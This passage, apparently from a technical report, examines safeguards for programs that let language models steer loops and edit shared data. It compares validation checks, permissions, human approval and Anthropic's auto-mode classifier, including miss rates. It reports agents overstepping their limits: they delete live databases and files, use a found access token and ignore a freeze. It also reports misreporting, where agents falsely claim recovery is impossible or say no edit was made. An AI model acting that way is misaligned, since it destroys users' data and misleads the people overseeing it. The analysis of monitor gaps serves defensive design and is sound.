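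Limits don't help when the model ends a loop too soon, so the program also needs a completeness check after the loop. In the shop, ordinary code would count the emails before the loop starts and record an outcome for each one during the loop, such as "order" or "no order". If there are 200 emails and only 126 outcomes, the program shouldn't save the orders as if they were complete. Matching numbers show that the loop reached every email, but not that each "no order" was correct, so someone should still read a sample of those emails.

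An even simpler safeguard is to not let the model end a loop that should cover every record. The shop's code can remove the closing message and then ask the model about each remaining email separately. Zhao and colleagues show this arrangement in an example that reviews software changes. Ordinary code selects the risky files and goes through all of them, and the model writes a note on each.

A search is different because it is supposed to stop before the end. In Nightjar's game example, the loop should stop at the first object that can heal the player, so counting the objects it processed can't show whether it stopped at the right one. Ordinary code can check the chosen object if the game stores healing power as a number, but there is no simple check if the model has to infer healing power from a description.

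### The endorsement rule from approximate computing

Research on unreliable hardware offers a stricter rule about what may decide a branch. *EnerJ* (Sampson, Dietl and colleagues, 2011) extends Java for computers that save energy by allowing occasional errors in some memory and arithmetic. The programmer marks data that may contain such errors as approximate, and all other data stays precise. The compiler rejects code that copies an approximate value into a precise variable.

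That alone wouldn't stop approximate data from affecting precise data. Suppose `val` is approximate and a program sets the precise variable `flag` to true if `val` equals 5 and to false otherwise. The program never copies `val`, but an error in `val` can still make `flag` wrong. EnerJ therefore also forbids approximate values in the conditions of `if` and `while` statements. To use one anyway, a programmer has to write `if (endorse(val == 5))`, certifying that the possible error won't cause unwanted results. Sampson and colleagues prove that approximate data can't affect precise data in a simplified version of the language without endorsements. They call the rule against approximate conditions conservative because it applies even when the branch changes only approximate data.

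The rule fits the schema version of the citation program well. All the model's output would count as approximate, and the line that exits the loop would become `if endorse(q_out.break_flag)`. A reviewer could search for `endorse` and find every place where the model's output determines what runs next.

Endorsement is harder to apply to shared program state. A Nightjar `break` doesn't pass through an `if` statement, so the programmer would have to endorse labels for each prompt, which is close to what Nighthawk's `deny` list does. EnerJ also keeps the length of every array precise, so a loop over approximate data still runs the right number of times, but a model with live access can add and remove entries. Once a prompt has edited the citation graph, how many times any later loop over `graph.edges` runs depends on the model, so that loop would need an endorsement too.

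The reasons for endorsing a value also differ. EnerJ's errors are occasional hardware faults, and a few wrong pixels hardly matter in an image. A single wrong `break` can lose most of a batch, and planted text can cause one. Endorsing the `break` seems reasonable in the citation program, because a user whose session ends by mistake will notice and can start again. In the shop, which runs unattended, the programmer should endorse it only if a completeness check follows the loop. A program that leaves most decisions to a model would need so many endorsements that programmers might start adding them without thinking.

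### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

The main objection to all these restrictions is that some tasks have no known sequence of steps. Zhao and colleagues argue that a procedure stored as fixed code can't adapt to new situations. Written guidance can adapt, but a model can skip a step. Flexibility mattered for their research questions. DeepSeek ran an average of 15.5 searches per question, and each could depend on what the previous ones had found, so a programmer couldn't have written them out beforehand.

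The same test also suggests that stopping too soon can lead to worse results. GPT-5.4 mini, set to low reasoning effort, explored little and answered 9.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 27.1% for DeepSeek. It found 16.2% of the relevant documents, while DeepSeek found 34.5%. The compiler couldn't detect a premature answer, because an answer is text whether it's based on one search or 20. The two models differ in other ways too, so early stopping may explain only part of the gap.

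Direct evidence against fixed control flow is weaker than it may seem. Cheng and colleagues' low scores for code written before the program ran can't isolate the effect of a fixed sequence, because the model also wrote that code without seeing any data. On the AgentDojo tasks, CaMeL, which settles its plan before reading any untrusted data, completed more tasks than LACUNA in three of four areas with the model o4-mini. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it completed only 1.4% of the travel tasks, compared with LACUNA's 63.6%, so the choice of model may matter more than the fixed plan. (Zhao and colleagues took CaMeL's figures from an earlier paper and didn't run it again themselves.)

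Letting the model decide when to stop is usually necessary in an open-ended search, but it adds little to a loop over a known list. In an open-ended search, the programmer can require the model to finish with either "found" or "gave up" and to list the sources it opened. Ordinary code can then compare that list with the program's own log of tool calls, and a person could see whether an answer labelled "found" came from a single search.

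## Which errors validation and permissions catch

Validation checks the result of a model's edit against rules that a person has written. Permissions block certain edits before the model can make them. Both work best when the programmer knows what the edit should be, which is hard to predict if users can type any request.

### Four checks on one edit

When a user asks the citation program to make paper 5 cite paper 14, `edges[14]` should change from {2, 7, 8, 13, 24} to {2, 5, 7, 8, 13, 24}. Ordinary code can apply four checks to the new graph.

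- *Schema validation* checks fields and types. Every paper must be a whole number.
- An *invariant* must always hold. Here, every paper in a citation must also be in the list of papers.
- A *frame condition* states what an operation must leave unchanged. Here, nothing outside `edges[14]` may change.
- A *postcondition* states what must be true after the operation. Here, `edges[14]` must equal the old set plus 5.

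| What the model did | Schema | Invariant | Frame condition | Postcondition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed nothing | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Replaced `edges[14]` with {5} | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Added 99, which is not a paper, instead of 5 | Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Added 5 correctly, but also removed 24 from `edges[13]` | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |

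The schema catches none of these errors, because every result is a well-formed graph. Only the postcondition detects the missing edit and the overwritten set. The overwritten set does more harm because it loses five real citations, and a looser postcondition such as "5 must be in `edges[14]`" would miss it.

Even the exact postcondition misses the last error, because the damage is in `edges[13]`, which it doesn't check. The postcondition and the frame condition together catch all four errors, so the invariant adds nothing for this request. However, the invariant is the only one of the three that the programmer can write before knowing what the user will ask for.

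### An exact condition is almost the program

In Python, the postcondition is one line:

```
new.edges[14] == old.edges[14] | {5}
```

The `|` combines two sets, and `==` tests whether two values are equal. Replacing `==` with `=` makes the same line perform the edit. The condition only has to name the right set and the right paper.

Checking a school timetable for clashes is much easier than finding one without any, so a postcondition for that task takes much less work than the solution. This is rarely true of small changes to records.

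The program could ask a model to turn each request into a postcondition, which might catch a slip in the edit but not a misunderstanding of the data. In the failed run that Cheng and colleagues show, a postcondition based on the model's backwards reading of the graph would be `new.edges[5] == old.edges[5] | {14}`, which the unchanged graph already meets.

Frame conditions are often easier to obtain. Four of the six test requests call for no edit, so the graph must not change during those requests. To check this, the program needs only the type of request, which users could indicate through separate buttons for questions and edits.

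In late 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, the agent deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes, and reported that it hadn't edited the notes he had asked about. He later recovered the files through Dropbox. A simple frame condition that no file may disappear would have caught the deletion, even though nobody could have listed the correct page numbers beforehand.

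### Checks that a programmer can write in advance

A programmer writes an invariant once, and it applies to every later request. It can also catch a half-finished edit, depending on the order of the steps. If the code that removes paper 0 deletes it from the list of papers first and crashes before clearing it from every set, the invariant fails. If the code starts with the sets and crashes partway, paper 0 is still in the list, so every citation joins two existing papers and the graph passes.

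An invariant can also be too strict. In the printed graph, no chain of citations leads back to its starting point. A careful programmer might make this a rule, because papers mostly cite older papers. But paper 14 already cites paper 5, so the edit that makes paper 5 cite paper 14 would break the rule, and the program would reject it even though the model had carried out the request correctly. A warning would be better here, since papers written at the same time sometimes cite each other.

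Limits on the size of a change have a similar problem. A limit of one added citation and no removals would stop the model from replacing `edges[14]` with {5} and from deleting a citation elsewhere, but it would also block the request to remove paper 0, which deletes nine citations. Raising the limit to ten changes per request would allow that removal, but it would also allow the replacement of `edges[14]`, which makes only six changes. A size limit is therefore most useful against accidents much larger than any normal request.

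There seem to be no published measurements of how many wrong edits such invariants and limits catch, so programmers have to judge them from examples like these.

Another option is to carry out the request twice, on separate copies of the graph, and accept the result only if the two copies match. If each attempt has a 2% chance of being wrong, independently of the other, a wrong result will be accepted in at most 0.04% of cases (0.02²). The copies will differ in about 4% of cases, which someone will have to review. But if the 2% consists of requests that the model misreads in the same way every time, both copies will contain the same mistake and the comparison won't detect it.

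Real errors probably fall in between. The schema version of the citation program scored the same on repeated attempts, which suggests that they failed on the same requests but doesn't show whether the wrong answers matched. Using a different model for the second attempt should reduce shared mistakes. Either way, every edit requires two attempts.

### What people and models miss when they review changes

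If code can't decide whether an edit is right, a person can approve it first. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was built to ask before running commands or modifying files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that this led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. To find out what people miss, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which had no real effect if approved. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%). The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or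 more other requests.

If 2% of data edits were wrong and reviewers caught the wrong ones at the same rate, about 17 of the 20 wrong edits in every 1,000 would get through. The comparison is rough because the testers may have been less careful with none of their own data at stake, but a dangerous command is also easier to spot than a plausible wrong number.

Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, uses a second model, called a *classifier*, to block the agent's actions that it classifies as risky. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). People and the classifier tended to miss the same commands. The testers refused six of the 116 commands that the classifier let through (5%), compared with 137 of the 937 that it blocked (15%). Having a person review the commands as well would have raised the number caught only from 937 to 943.

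Other tests of the classifier gave very different results.

| Test | Reviewer | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| One planted command in each of 1,053 sessions | Person | 86.4% |
| The same planted commands | Classifier | 11.0% |
| Synthetic attacks, before improvements | Classifier | 12% |
| Synthetic attacks, after improvements | Classifier | 7% |
| Anthropic's earlier figure for real use | Classifier | 17% |
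| 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks | Classifier | 81% |

Anthropic worked on the synthetic attacks with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. The last row comes from an independent study, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), and Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises its results. The study's tasks made the user's aim clear but left other things unclear, such as which systems the agent was allowed to touch. Many misses happened because the classifier didn't review certain file edits, so an agent could make a risky change by editing a file instead of running a command. Anthropic has strengthened the classifier since its launch, so the current version may do better.

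This gap matters for shared program state because the main risk there is edits to data. A reviewer that looks for destructive commands would have no reason to flag `graph.edges[13].add(5)`. To catch a wrong edit, it would need to compare each change with the user's request, and the model judges in the document-editing study were not very reliable at a similar task.

Anthropic also had a model regrade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users choose the mode themselves, so the two groups of sessions may have involved different kinds of work. All of these comparisons between people and the classifier come from Anthropic, which sells the product.

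Many users avoid permission requests. By June 2026, nearly half of those using Claude Code's command line had written a rule that approves some commands in advance. The rule was often as broad as "any Python command", which permits almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all of these requests turned off.

People seem to pay more attention when they are asked to approve more at once. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of single permission requests. They may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as having a better idea. Still, users would probably answer more carefully if the citation program asked them once, with the complete list of changes, than if it asked about each effect.

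### Five ways to limit a permission

A permission can also rule out an edit without anyone having to review it. How much it rules out depends on what it limits.

| What the permission limits | Example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Name | The model may use `graph` but not `accounts` | Any citation can change |
| Object | It may change only the set `edges[14]` | {5} can replace the whole set |
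| Field | It may change `edges` but not `nodes` | Any citation can still change |
| Operation | It may add to a set but not remove from it | It can add 99, or the wrong paper |
| Time | It may edit until the prompt finishes | Everything that the other limits allow |

A programmer can combine these limits so that the model may only add an existing paper to `edges[14]`. The model then can't cause the last three errors in the table of checks, but it can still add the wrong paper or do nothing. The programmer can't name `edges[14]` until the user has made the request, though, so a permission this narrow has the same problem as the postcondition.

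References make it harder to limit permissions by object. Suppose someone adds paper 25, the journal version of paper 14, by writing `edges[25] = edges[14]`. Both entries now refer to the same set, so a model permitted to change only `edges[14]` will change `edges[25]` too. The permission wouldn't prevent this, but a frame condition would detect it by comparing every entry of the graph before and after the edit.

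Links between folders can cause the same problem. In September 2026, SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reported on an agent rebuilding a test environment that contained *junctions*, which are links to folders stored elsewhere on the computer. The agent treated the junctions as ordinary folders, followed them into the live project, and deleted about 48,000 files in under two minutes. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*, the source of that report, identifies the agent as Claude Code and describes the deletion as alleged.

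Three kinds of restriction are common in practice. They protect against different mistakes.

A *read-only default* suits prompts used only to answer questions, but programmers have to apply it to everything the model can reach. Python's `MappingProxyType` provides a read-only view of a dictionary, but it protects only the top level. The model can't replace `edges[14]` with another set through this view, but it can still add 5 to the existing set or empty it. To prevent that, the sets themselves would have to be an immutable type such as `frozenset`. Even then, a model that can run any Python code might find another route to the original graph, so giving the model a deep copy in a separate process is safer.

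*Narrow functions*, such as `add_citation`, suit prompts that need to edit the program's data. They can prevent the model from overwriting or deleting that data, but the model can still choose the wrong paper or fail to call the function.

*Expiring rights* limit the damage from permissions that are no longer needed. For example, in Nightjar, code that the model runs through `Exec` could save a reference to the graph in another object, where a later prompt might use it. LACUNA's capture checking is designed to prevent this. Expiry doesn't prevent mistakes while the right is valid, and even a two-minute right gives an agent time to do a lot of damage.

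### Databases and files that agents deleted

The nearest public record to errors in a program's memory concerns databases and files.

| Incident | Missing permission | Did a written instruction forbid it? | Was the data recovered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | A read-only limit on the live database during a freeze | Yes | Yes |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Limits on what an access token could do, where and for how long | Not in so many words | Yes, apparently in full |
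| Stock-options project, September 2026 | A limit that kept deletions inside the test folder | None reported | Not the file history; the reports don't mention the files |

Replit is a service that builds software from instructions in everyday language. Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, was testing its agent when it deleted his live database. According to Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025), Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes, and the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

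The agent had clear instructions. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) quotes one that told it to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". Lemkin had repeated the order not to make changes 11 times, according to @IT's *「11回止めたのに本番DBが消えた」*, a Japanese article on agent failures. But the freeze was only a written instruction, and the agent could still access and delete the live database.

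The agent then told Lemkin that recovery was impossible. The technology blogger Vanlightly writes that Lemkin ignored this, performed a rollback and got his data back. According to The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database*, Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have lost data that he could easily have restored.

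The deletion at PocketOS, which makes software for rental companies, depended on several weaknesses at once. The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 running in the code editor Cursor, and the cloud provider Railway hosted the data.

1. The agent was working in a *staging environment*, a copy of the system for testing, and ran into a problem with its login details.
2. It looked for another way in and found an access token in an unrelated file.
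3. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. In a post that The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* reprints, the founder, Jer Crane, says the company had no idea the token could also delete stored data.
4. The agent guessed that deleting a *volume*, a unit of storage, would affect only the staging environment. It sent one request, and the volume with the live database was gone.
5. The backups disappeared too, because they were on the same volume, as Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* explains.

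The deletion took nine seconds and a single request, so a limit on the number of requests wouldn't have prevented it. Restricting which operations the token allowed would have confined it to domain operations, and restricting which objects it could act on would have kept it away from the live system. An expiry date might have made the token useless before the agent found it.

Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) prints the agent's later explanation, which quotes a rule against running "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asks for them. The rule doesn't literally cover deleting a volume, which isn't a Git command, but its purpose clearly does. The explanation is also weak evidence of why the agent acted, because the model wrote it afterwards.

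Railway's 48-hour undo covered deletions made through its website, but not those made through its programming interface. Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports a 30-hour outage.

In another case, Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it, according to a Russian news report from July, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026). Backups restored only part of the data.

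These cases can't show how often agents damage data, because nobody publishes how many tasks went well. They also over-represent deletions, because a single wrong number wouldn't make the news.

### What developers have changed

Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that deletions through the programming interface would be reversible for 48 hours, as deletions through its other route already were. daily.dev's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a summary of the company's own account, adds that Railway now delays the deletion of backups and is working on tokens with narrower permissions. Railway also offers agents a separate connection with short-lived tokens.

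*Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026), written for the database tool company Prisma, reports that the company's new version no longer has the dangerous command for resetting a database. The new version also verifies every step of a *migration*, a planned change to a database. Such checks are practical because a developer settles the steps of a migration before it runs, whereas the citation program's task isn't known until the user types a request. Neither company's changes would stop an agent from putting a plausible but wrong value in the right kind of field.

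Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. In auto mode, Claude Code ignores users' broadest rules, such as one that approves any Python command, because they would let commands skip the classifier that decides whether to approve them. The classifier now receives a summary of what a Git command would affect before running one that could discard unsaved work. It should never approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address.

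If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. The hardest cases therefore go to human reviewers, who caught far fewer of the dangerous commands than the classifier did in Anthropic's test.
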